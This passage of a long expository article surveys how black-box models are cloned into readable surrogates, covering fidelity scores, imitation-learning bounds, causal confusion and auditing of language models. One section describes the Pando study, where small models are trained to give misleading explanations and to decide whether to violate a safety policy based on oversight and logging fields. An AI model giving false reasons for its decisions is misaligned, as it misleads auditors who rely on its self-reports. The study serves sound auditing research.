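In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80 percent of incomes. In that range, the clone's fidelity was about 0.65 and its typical error was clearly larger than the network's. In the richest areas, which neither model had trained on, fidelity was again about 0.65, but the clone had the smaller error. The network's predictions were much worse there, which the fidelity score didn't reflect. In the poorest areas, fidelity fell to 0.29.

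### Matching the answers with different inputs

Fidelity scores also don't show whether a clone uses the same inputs as its original. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *Interpreting Random Forests*, which compared 12 ways to turn a random forest into something readable on 67 real datasets and 11 simulated tasks. The clones could learn from the forest's training records, so the results show what is possible with access that an outsider doesn't have.

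Nine of the methods need only the forest's predictions. They include ordinary decision trees, linear models, and SLIM, which builds a tree with a small linear model in each leaf. The other three use the trees inside the forest. One picks the most typical tree, another builds a new tree that resembles the existing ones, and the third, inTrees, collects rules from the branches and keeps a short list of the best.

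No method was best on every measure. SLIM generally matched the forest's predictions best when the output was a number, and inTrees had the strongest overall results when it was a category. In the simulated classification tasks, the method that picks a typical tree from the forest came closest to the forest's choice of inputs. The method that builds a new representative tree produced the most compact clones. An outsider couldn't use any of the three methods that look inside the forest.

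The simulated tasks let us check a clone's inputs against the truth. One task has 20 inputs, and the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of two particular inputs is switched on. The other 18 have no direct effect. If a clone uses one of those 18, either the forest learned a chance pattern from its 100 training examples or the clone introduced the mistake. Comparing the clone's inputs with the forest's helps to tell which.

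Two models can give the same outputs on real records while using different inputs if those inputs are correlated. Suppose the lender's model uses how long applicants have held their job, and nearly everyone with a long-held job is over 40. A clone that uses age instead would agree with the lender's model on most real applicants, and an auditor relying on the clone might wrongly accuse the lender of age discrimination.

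An outsider can use unrealistic queries to separate the effect of age from that of time in the job, by inventing a 25-year-old with seven years in the same job and a 60-year-old who started last week and comparing the lender's decisions. Realistic queries would rarely include either person. The queries that best reveal which inputs a model uses can therefore differ from those that give a reliable fidelity score for its everyday decisions, so an outsider may need to send both kinds and report the results separately.

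## Cloning agents that act over time

The lender's model scores each application separately, so a wrong answer from its clone has no effect on the next applicant. A model that drives a car is a *policy*, meaning that it chooses an action in each state of an environment, and each action affects the next state. If a clone steers slightly too far left, the car ends up near the edge of the road. The original may never have been in that state, in which case the clone has no examples of what to do there and will probably make another mistake.

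Agents are in one respect easier for an outsider to study than models such as a lender's, whose inputs depend on who applies. A driving model's inputs come from the road and its own actions, so anyone with a realistic simulator can run the original and record the states it encounters, without seeing its training data. However, the clone encounters different states once it takes control.

### How small errors compound

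Suppose a clone acts differently from the original in 1 percent of the states that the original visits, independently at each step. Its fidelity on those states is 99 percent. The chance that it completes a 100-step run without a single different action is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

In the other 63 percent of runs, the clone at some point leaves the original's path, and the 99 percent figure no longer applies.

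Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the run's length. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the share of the original's states in which the clone acts differently. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and write $J$ for the expected total cost of a run. The chance that the clone acts differently at least once is at most $T\varepsilon$, the sum of the chances for each step. Until that happens, both models take the same actions and pay the same costs. Afterwards the clone can lose at most 1 per step, or $T$ in total. Multiplying the two gives

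$$J(f_C) \le J(f_O) + T^2\varepsilon$$

On a cliff road where one wrong turn ends the run, a clone with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step loses an average of about 5 steps in a 100-step run and about 368 in a 1,000-step run. It therefore loses about 75 times as many steps when the run is ten times as long.

Errors can also build up without a disaster. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the model is wrong 1 percent of the time when given the correct previous item, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 when it has to use its own predictions. One wrong item makes the following ones wrong too, until another error cancels it.

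### DAgger: querying the original where the clone goes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the original's answers in the states that the clone reaches:

1. Let the original act, record its states and actions, and train a first clone on them.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the original what it would do in each of those states.
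4. Add the answers to all the earlier ones and train a new clone on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the clone that does best in testing.

This leads to a better bound. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the clone's error rate on the states that it visits itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the original takes over straight afterwards. Imagine a run in which the clone controls the first $t$ steps and the original controls the rest. Giving the clone one more step changes a single action, which adds at most $u$ if the two models differ there and nothing if they agree. Going from no steps under the clone's control to all $T$ takes $T$ such changes, so

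$$J(f_C) \le J(f_O) + uT\varepsilon$$

This bound is linear in $T$ as long as $u$ doesn't grow with the length of the run, which is true when the original can recover from a mistake. If a good driver loses the equivalent of three steps getting back to the middle of the road, a clone with an error rate of 1 percent loses at most 3 steps in 100. On the cliff road nobody can recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. If we count only disagreements with the original, $u$ is at most 1.

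DAgger can't make $\varepsilon$ small if the clone lacks capacity. Its guarantee compares the clone with the best model of the permitted type, and even the best decision tree with three questions may drive poorly.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The clones steered using a shrunken image of the screen. With plain cloning, more laps of human driving didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the clone stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

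They also cloned a planning program that plays Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the plain clone never learned what to do when it was right next to one, and often got stuck there. Clones trained with DAgger reached the same position during training, were given the action the planner would take there, and learned to get out.

Step 3 is tedious for a person, who has to say what they would do in thousands of situations that the clone got into. A model can answer in moments, so DAgger is practical for an outsider who has somewhere safe to run the clone and can query the original on any state. If the original has a memory, the outsider must also be able to submit the recent history. Someone with only a recording of the original's behavior can't use DAgger, because the recording doesn't show what the original would do in states that only the clone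 reaches.

### When recordings are enough

Recordings may be more useful than the quadratic bound implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze clones that output a probability for each action and train with *log loss*, a penalty equal to the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the clone gave to the original's action. They assume that the original doesn't act randomly and that one of the candidate clones is identical to it. If $\Pi$ is the set of candidates, $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $n$ is the number of recorded runs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone's expected reward falls short of the original's by at most

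$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 recorded runs guarantee a loss of at most 1 percent of the maximum reward. This number is the same whether each run has 100 steps or 10,000. The older analysis of plain cloning has an extra factor equal to the length of the run.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The clone and the original pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree during a run is the same whichever one is in control. A clone that matches the original's complete runs will therefore also do well on its own. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones' shortfall didn't grow with run length.

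Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the original can't improve on this in general without further assumptions about the candidates. But their result depends on the same rule applying at every step, and DAgger can still need fewer runs if the clone has to learn a separate rule for each one. If the original acts randomly, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of their length, even under log loss.

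The most important assumption for a readable clone is that one of the candidates is identical to the original. If so, more recordings push the error rate towards zero fast enough to make up for longer runs. But a small tree usually can't represent a neural network exactly, so its error rate might stay at 1 percent however many runs the builder records, and the quadratic bound still applies to it. Foster and colleagues say their comparison of recordings with queries may not account for this situation.

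### Spending a small tree's questions on costly states

If a small tree has to make mistakes, it is better to make them where they do little harm. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a version of DAgger called VIPER that does this. It uses the original's *Q-values*. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the original acts from then on. VIPER gives each state the weight

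$$w(s) = Q\big(s, f_O(s)\big) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the original's action and the worst one available. On an empty straight road, the original's action might lead to a reward of 90 and the worst action to 88, for a weight of 2. At the edge of a cliff the two might be 90 and 5, for a weight of 85. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to their weights, so the cliff-edge state appears about 42 times as often, and the tree has more reason to use a question on it.

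The table gives the scores of four neural networks and the trees extracted from them. The node counts include both questions and leaves.

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Tree's nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

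For a perfect score on Atari Pong, DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER. To score 20 out of 21, it needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper on finding the best tree of a given size directly, reports that smaller trees could perform as well as VIPER's. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), VIPER's trees perform poorly when a tree is a bad approximation of the original.

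The Pong tree also had an easier input than the network it copied: seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, instead of images. Even so, it contains 384 questions, too many to read as a whole. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees because a computer can prove things about them. They tried to prove that their tree for a toy version of Pong never loses, but the checking program found a case in which it does. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it.

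The neural network didn't make this mistake. The researchers repaired the tree by adding a question at the top, then proved that the new version never loses. The proof is useful to someone who wants to run the tree instead of the network, but it doesn't establish anything about the network.

High scores don't show that a tree is faithful either. Bastani and colleagues describe an artificial task in which the original walks left along a row of states and turns down at one of them to collect a reward. A clone that always goes left differs from the original at only one step but earns nothing. Another clone always goes right, disagrees with the original almost everywhere, and finds a different reward that is nearly as large. VIPER's measure assigns less error to the clone that goes right. That is sensible for building a controller, but an auditor would learn almost nothing about the original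 from that clone.

VIPER also needs the original's Q-values, or action probabilities from which to estimate them, so an outsider who sees only the chosen action can't use it directly. With a simulator, they could instead try each possible action in a state, let the original finish the run, and compare the total rewards.

### Five ways to train the same small tree

An algorithm called AggreVaTe works in much the same way. The clone acts up to a random step and takes an exploratory action, then the original finishes the run, and the result is used to measure how good that action was. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Interpretability and performance comparisons of decision tree surrogate models produced by AGGREVATE*, Wols (2022) used AggreVaTe to train decision trees and compared them with trees from four other methods. One of these methods, GAIL, trains a clone to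 produce runs that resemble the original's.

The table shows the average score, with the number of nodes in brackets. Higher scores are better, so −80 beats −90. In mountain car, the agent has to rock a weak car back and forth to get it up a hill, and in acrobot it has to swing a two-part arm above a certain height.

| Method | Mountain car | Cart-pole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −125 | 475.5 | −180.5 |
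| Plain cloning | −120.8 (3) | 207.2 (9) | −94.5 (5) |
| DAgger | −120.3 (3) | 499.8 (7) | −83.5 (5) |
| GAIL | −119.2 (3) | 498.2 (11) | −83.0 (7) |
| VIPER | −119.6 (3) | 500 (15) | −84.4 (7) |
| AggreVaTe | −120.4 (3) | 488.4 (5) | −85.5 (3) |

Plain cloning did badly only on cart-pole, where a small mistake can tip the pole into positions the original rarely visits. The GAIL and VIPER results come from two fellow students who cloned different originals, so the original's scores in the table apply only to the other three methods.

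Most of the clones did better than their original. On acrobot, the original took about 180 steps on average and varied a great deal between runs, while the DAgger tree took about 84. Wols thinks the trees learned mainly from the original's best runs. Researchers saw a similar "clean-up" when they cloned pilots. Someone who studied only the tree would therefore think the original was much more reliable than it was.

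The trees also differ in which inputs they use. On acrobot, the tree from plain cloning uses the speed of one joint, while the trees from DAgger and AggreVaTe use the speed of the other. All three copy the same original, so which joint a tree uses depends at least partly on the training method.

### Finding the inputs an agent uses

These tasks have two to six inputs, all known to the builder. In traffic, a driver could be responding to almost any combination of speeds and distances. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, therefore started with eight simple operations, such as "find the next vehicle ahead" and "subtract one speed from another". They combined these into 308 candidate features, and a tree-learning program selected which ones to use.

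The researchers recorded simulated cars on five tracks and trained on 125,000 examples, without querying the two controllers that drove the cars. They had written both controllers themselves. One was a tree with 39 leaves that used six of the candidate features. The other took more vehicles into account and adjusted its speed in a way that no finite tree can copy exactly.

Even the smallest trees they evaluated predicted more than 90 percent of actions correctly on average. When moderately pruned trees drove, clones of the simpler controller crashed or brought traffic to a halt in one or two of 100 runs of up to 1,000 steps, and clones of the other controller did so in three or four. Plain cloning probably worked well here because trees can represent one controller exactly and the other almost exactly, and because the recordings covered many traffic situations. Trees trained only on the smallest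 track did badly on the other tracks.

The choice of features mattered even more. Bewley and colleagues trained another tree on a plausible set of features that described nearby vehicles but left out junctions. This tree predicted actions less accurately and couldn't drive. An outsider who doesn't know what an agent responds to could easily leave out important features in the same way.

### Braking because the brake light is on

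A clone can also rely on the wrong input when the right ones are available. Suppose it learns to drive from pictures that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The clone learns to brake when the light is on, and its predictions on held-out recordings are very accurate. But when the clone drives by itself, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so it never starts braking for a pedestrian.

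This is the main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). *Causal confusion* means that a clone bases its actions on something that accompanies the original's reason for acting, instead of on the reason itself. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the dashboard light is on in all of them whenever the driver brakes. Giving the clone less information can help, because a clone that can't see the dashboard has to rely on its view of the road.

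De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained clones to drive in a realistic video game. Only one of the two clones could see where the car had recently been.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
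| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The clone with the history predicted the recorded driving better but drove much worse. A car's recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and a prediction that the driver will keep doing it is usually right. An auditor who compared the two clones only on recordings would have chosen the one that drove worse.

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train a single network to act on any subset of the inputs, by hiding a random selection each time. Then they experiment to find which subset contains the true causes. One way is to find states in which different subsets lead to very different actions, and query the original model there. If the picture shows a pedestrian but no brake light, a clone that relies on the light drives on, while a clone that relies on the road ahead stops, so the original's action shows which is right. The other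 way is to let clones with different subsets act and see which earn the most reward.

They tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games, after adding the agent's previous action to the inputs as a false clue. On mountain car and a hopping robot, both kinds of experiment identified the true causes. The experiments that queried the original needed few queries, while DAgger needed hundreds to reach a similar score on mountain car and tens of thousands on the hopping robot.

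On the Atari games, comparing rewards worked but querying the original didn't. Comparing rewards is less suitable for an audit, though, because it favors the inputs that work best, which may not be the ones the original uses. An auditor needs to find out if the original itself brakes because of the dashboard light.

The method also assumes that each input describes a separate fact. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of mountain car so that each one mixed several facts, the score after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. An outsider who can query a driving model may not need the full method if they already suspect that the model relies on a particular clue, such as the brake light. They can edit the brake light in or out of a picture and see whether the model's answer changes.

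Causal confusion remains a problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including robots that link their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. According to the paper, each case has needed its own fix or resource-intensive querying as in DAgger, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the clone towards the right part of the image using records of where human experts looked. That could help when the original is a person, but a black-box model provides no such record.

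### Predicting a robot without explaining it

An observer can also predict an agent very well without describing how it behaves. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) programmed a small robot with four behaviors and filmed it from above. In three, it took a straight, bent or zigzag path to a green circle. In the fourth, it went straight to the circle unless an obstacle blocked its view, in which case it stayed still.

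A neural network took the start of each scene as input and produced a picture of how the scene would end, with the robot's path drawn as a dark smear. Nobody specified which behavior the robot was following, or that circles and obstacles mattered. The pictures were right 98.5 percent of the time.

We could write the robot's fourth behavior as a decision tree with one question, whether the robot can see the circle. The network has about 570,000 parameters and outputs a picture, so a person can't read this rule from it directly. A researcher could guess the rule by testing the network on many scenes, but they could study the robot itself the same way.

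A tree would be readable, but somebody would first have to think of "can see the circle" and supply it as an input. The network learned this feature from raw images. The traffic experiment had the same difficulty, since its trees could drive only because the researchers had included features that described junctions.

### From a branch of the tree to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to make a cloned decision tree useful to people who don't want to read it. They use DAgger to train the tree on an agent's behavior. To explain an action, they put only the questions on the path that leads to it into words and give them to a language model with a description of the task, and the model writes an explanation. This can work even for a large tree, since each explanation uses a single path.

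Zhang and colleagues describe their method as using only observed states and actions. But it uses DAgger, which also needs the agent's actions in states that the tree reaches, so a fixed recording wouldn't be enough for the method as they built it.

Their main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers wrote the agents' rules, so they knew the correct explanations. A "Rescue" agent clears rubble as soon as it finds any, while a "Search" agent explores every room first. Some states are ambiguous because both agents would take the same action. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations identified the correct strategy in 20 ambiguous states for each type of agent.

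| What GPT-4 received | Rescue agent | Search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Path from the tree | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of the agent's behavior | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that an agent on a rescue mission would rescue people at once. Its explanations sounded reasonable but were wrong every time for the Search agent. The path corrected this because it included questions about unexplored rooms and none about rubble. The path helped less with details. Even with it, the explanations named the Search agent's exact goal only 35 percent of the time in the same ambiguous states.

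In one study, 29 people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with a tree-based explanation as with none, and 14 times as high as with an explanation based on examples of behavior, which suggests that the example-based explanations misled people. Explanations by a human expert did not lead to significantly better predictions than the tree-based explanations.

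People were poor judges of the explanations, though. They didn't clearly prefer explanations based on the tree to those based on examples, and they couldn't reliably tell which ones contained invented facts. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still rated it just as highly, because it could have been true of another agent.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not guaranteed to show how the agent really decides. They could check the explanations only because they had written the agents' rules. An outsider would have to test the explanations, for example by placing rubble next to a supposed Search agent in a building with unexplored rooms and seeing whether the agent walks past it.

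## Language models: do matching answers mean matching reasons?

Researchers can test explanations of language models by starting from a rule they already know, as in the search-and-rescue study. They train a model to follow the rule, give an investigator some of the model's answers, and check whether the investigator both makes the right predictions and identifies the right reasons. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 small models.

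### A hidden rule and ten answers

Each model answers yes or no to a description with ten named fields. In one of three scenarios, it decides whether to violate a safety policy, using fields such as the level of human oversight, whether logging is on and an estimate of the risk. In the other two, it decides whether to buy a car or pick a film. For each model, the researchers drew a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of the tree's answers, and kept only models that matched the tree on more than 95 percent of validation examples. A tree of depth 3 uses exactly three of the ten fields, and every path through it tests all three.

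The investigator, GPT-5.1, is also a language model. It receives ten random descriptions with the fine-tuned model's answers and writes a rule in plain English. The rule is a readable clone built from ten hard labels. GPT-4.1 then uses it to predict the fine-tuned model's answers to 90 other descriptions. Zhong and colleagues call the share of correct predictions "held-out accuracy", but it is a fidelity score because it measures agreement with the fine-tuned model.

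They also used an F1 score to measure whether the rule included the right fields. If the model decides by logging, oversight and risk, and the clone lists logging and the user's trust score, then half of the clone's fields are right. It has found one of the three true fields, so its F1 score is 40 percent. The table gives the results for models that were not trained to explain themselves. The last column shows what a clone would score by listing all ten fields every time.

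| Depth of the hidden tree | Held-out accuracy | Score for naming the right fields | Score for naming all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 92.5% | 18% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 75.5% | 33% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 44.5% | 46% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 34.0% | 57% |

The investigator usually found both the answers and the reasons with one or two fields, but found neither at depth 4. The researchers balanced the trees so that each answer came up 40 to 60 percent of the time. A clone that always gave the more common answer would therefore score 50 to 60 percent.

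Ten answers don't contain enough information to identify the deeper trees. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, and if they are equally common, ten random queries reach fewer than eight of them on average. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rules, but there are more than 35,000 balanced ways to assign answers to the leaves, even when the four fields and every threshold are known.

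These scores are therefore weak evidence about clones built from thousands or millions of queries. With only ten named fields and unlimited queries, an ordinary tree-learning program would probably recover most of the hidden rules.

### Honest and misleading explanations

Unlike the lender's model, a language model can also be asked why it gave an answer. Zhong and colleagues controlled how much this helped by training the models in three ways. Some learned only to answer. Others learned to add a short, honest reason, such as that oversight was low and logging was off. A third group learned to give reasons from a rule that shared no fields with the real one. To get an explanation, they started the model's reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let it continue.

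The table shows average held-out accuracy across all depths. The last three rows replace the explanation with information from inside the model.

| What the investigator received | No explanation training | Honest explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Answers and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Answers and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
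| Answers and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Answers and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Honest explanations helped more than any method of looking inside the model, and they also raised the score for naming the right fields from 60.1 to 80.5 percent. Misleading explanations lowered that score from 64.2 to 56.2 percent, and the investigator named the false fields more often than chance. The ten real answers gave the investigator some protection, since a false rule will often contradict them, but not enough to make it ignore the explanations.

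An outsider can't tell in advance which type of model they have. As with the brake light, they could change only the field the model says it used and see whether the answer changes.

### What internal access adds

*Attribution* methods measure how much each part of an input affected the output. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly, while relevance patching passes credit for the output back through the network to each field. These two were the only methods with access to the model's internals that consistently helped. The others included reading the words that a model's intermediate layers point towards, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features.

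Relevance patching mostly showed which fields mattered. At depth 4, it raised the score for naming the right fields from 34.0 to 56.7 percent, but held-out accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent, because the investigator still didn't know the thresholds or how the fields combined. Most of the other methods gave high scores to particular fields whether or not the hidden rule used them, so they showed that the model had read a field but not that the field affected the decision.

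Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal method can add. Let $D$ be the queries and answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of the internal method, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Write $\text{Acc}^\star$ for the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets. Then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

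The conditional mutual information $I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)$ measures how much information $W$ adds about the model's next answer when the earlier answers, the explanation and the new input are already known. If $W$ adds none, it can't improve the best possible accuracy. If it adds a hundredth of a bit, it can raise that accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points.

This is why a benchmark has to control the model's descriptions of itself. If an honest explanation already reveals the rule, a method that examines the model's internals can add nothing, however well it works.

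The limit applies to perfect predictors, though, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. A program that took a vote among many decision trees consistent with the same ten answers predicted 77.1 percent correctly, compared with 75.0 percent for GPT-5.1. The program had an advantage because it considered only trees and the rule was a tree, but GPT-5.1 may also have missed things that the answers implied. An internal method could help an imperfect investigator just by making existing evidence easier to see.

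Relevance patching had an advantage of about 10 points when the investigator had three answers, and this advantage shrank as the number of answers rose towards 50. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent try to improve the investigator. After 78 experiments in about 25 hours, the gain over relevance patching was only one or two points.

The investigator never chose its own queries. If it could, it might change one field at a time, as with the lender's red flags, and any field that reversed the answer would have to be part of the rule. Zhong and colleagues call such adaptive querying a natural next step, especially for deep trees, where random queries often miss informative branches.

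The results also come from a single 2-billion-parameter model, which was lightly fine-tuned to follow a simple rule and given all the relevant facts in labeled fields. A much larger model that reads ordinary text may rely on features that nobody has listed.

### Rules for models that read text

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits rules to language models that classify ordinary text, where no one knows the true rule. The main tests used small Qwen models fine-tuned for six yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam, sarcasm or toxic comments.

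A rule needs inputs, and choosing them is the hard part with text. J-Miner takes them from inside the classifier. It translates the activity at each word and in each of several layers into the vocabulary words that this activity most favors. If "worse" is among them, the variable "worse" is switched on, even if the word doesn't appear in the text. J-Miner ranks the variables by how differently they behave when the classifier gives one answer or the other, and keeps the top $K$. It then fits a weighted sum to the classifier's answers:

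$$z = b + w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_K c_K$$

Each $c_j$ is 1 if variable $j$ is on and 0 otherwise, and the clone answers "yes" when $z$ is above zero. People can read this rule as a scorecard, with points for and against "yes".

With one variable, the clone matched an average of 76.7 percent of the classifiers' decisions on held-out texts. With 16 variables, it matched 88.8 percent. Always giving the most common answer would have matched between 50 and 57 percent, depending on the task.

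An outsider can't see the internal variables, so the closest substitute they could build is a rule that checks which words appear in the text. Gao and colleagues tested this on five of the tasks. A rule with 32 words matched 74.6 percent of decisions, while a J-Miner rule with one internal variable matched 80.4 percent. This comparison favors the outsider, because the word rules were learned from real texts instead of invented ones.

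The fidelity scores are less impressive once we look at the classifiers' mistakes. The classifiers were right 85.5 to 98 percent of the time, so any clone that is usually right will usually agree with them. On the 281 held-out texts that a classifier got wrong, the J-Miner rules gave the same wrong answer 66.2 percent of the time, and the word rules did so 50.9 percent of the time.

Gao and colleagues then kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the classifiers' answers. Fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7 percent, and the refitted rules still repeated 63.7 percent of the classifiers' errors. The clones therefore resembled the classifiers mostly because of the choice of variables and because both were usually right.

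The researchers also trained a small model to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the rules could run without the classifier. When the model was trained only to reproduce the variables, the resulting clone matched 91.1 percent of the classifiers' decisions. Training it to match the decisions as well raised this to 93.3 percent. However, the second version didn't reproduce the variables more faithfully, so it was no closer to the evidence inside the classifier. Its predictions just shifted the score towards the classifier's answer more often.

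Other ways of building such clones also need something that an outsider may not have or can't trust. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) treats a model's hidden states as arguments for and against a claim and combines them with fixed rules. The resulting clone agrees with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 97 percent of true-or-false decisions, but it needs access to the hidden states.

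*LAMP* (2025) fits a local linear model to a language model's decisions, using the language model's stated reasons as inputs. This requires only text access, but Pando's misleading models show that stated reasons can point to the wrong inputs. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) trains a clone that compares a text with typical example sentences. The examples are easy to read, but a text's resemblance to one of them doesn't show which part of the text affected the original model.

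### When an open model stands in for a closed one

Another option is to study an existing model instead of training a clone. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked whether open models can stand in for closed ones, whose weights outsiders can't see, without being trained to imitate them. One stand-in, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, is *inspectable*, since anyone can download it and examine its weights, but nobody can read it like a small decision tree.

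The main test uses BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages, each with a true-or-false question. Chlenski and colleagues compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, which makes 55 pairs. For each question $x$, they recorded a model's *log-odds*:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x)$$

Log-odds are positive if the model favors "true" and negative if it favors "false", and they are further from zero the more confident it is. The researchers then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. The attribution of sentence $i$ is

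$$\Delta\ell(x,i) = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without } i)$$

If a model gives "true" a probability of 90 percent and "false" 10 percent, the log-odds of "true" are 2.2. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 60 and 40 percent, the log-odds fall to 0.4, and the sentence's attribution is the difference, 1.8.

*Prediction fidelity* measures how well one model's log-odds match another's across all the questions. *Attribution fidelity* does the same for the effects of the deletions. Both use $r^2$, the squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 if there is no linear relationship:

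$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

Here $S$ is the stand-in and $T$ is the target. Two models could give the same log-odds on every question but base them on different sentences. Prediction fidelity would then be perfect and attribution fidelity would be low.

The median pair had a prediction fidelity of 0.718 and an attribution fidelity of 0.451. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median attribution fidelity to 0.168. The drop was just as large between open models that always give the same output for the same input, so random variation doesn't explain it.

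A score of 0.451 is far from both random and perfect agreement. Repeated runs of the same models suggested that random variation alone would allow a score of at least 0.913. When the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among similar parts of the prompt, for questions with the same correct answer and the same replies from both models, the median score was 0.175. Most of that came from deleting the question itself, which affects every model. For sentences in the passage, the shuffled score was only 0.017, compared with a real score of 0.404, so the models do rely on some of the same evidence.

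### Holding the correct answer fixed

Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models often give the same answer for different reasons. However, part of the gap between the two scores comes from how prediction fidelity works.

Suppose two models' log-odds average 3 when the correct answer is "true" and −3 when it is "false". Around these averages, each model's log-odds vary by about one unit, independently of the other's. If half the questions have each answer, prediction fidelity is 0.81, but it is that high only because both models can tell true from false. Among the questions whose answer is "true", fidelity is zero.

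Attributions mostly avoid this effect because each one is a difference between two log-odds for the same question. The researchers therefore recalculated both scores for questions with the same correct answer:

| Questions included | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity | Pairs where prediction fidelity is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
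| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap nearly disappears once the correct answer is fixed, and it reverses if both models also have to be right. Selection partly explains the last two rows, since requiring both models to be right removes many of the questions on which their log-odds differ most. Even so, the original medians don't prove that models generally agree more about answers than about reasons.

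Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in, because pairs with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94). An outsider who can compare only the models' answers could use those to pick the best of several open models, but would then need to test attributions separately.

Looking inside the stand-in can also be misleading. The open models attended to very similar parts of the prompt, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. But one model's attention to a sentence barely predicted whether deleting that sentence would push another model towards "true" or "false" (a median of 0.002). Simple deletions, which need no internal access, were much better evidence of what affected an answer.

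### Where Qwen can explain GPT-4o

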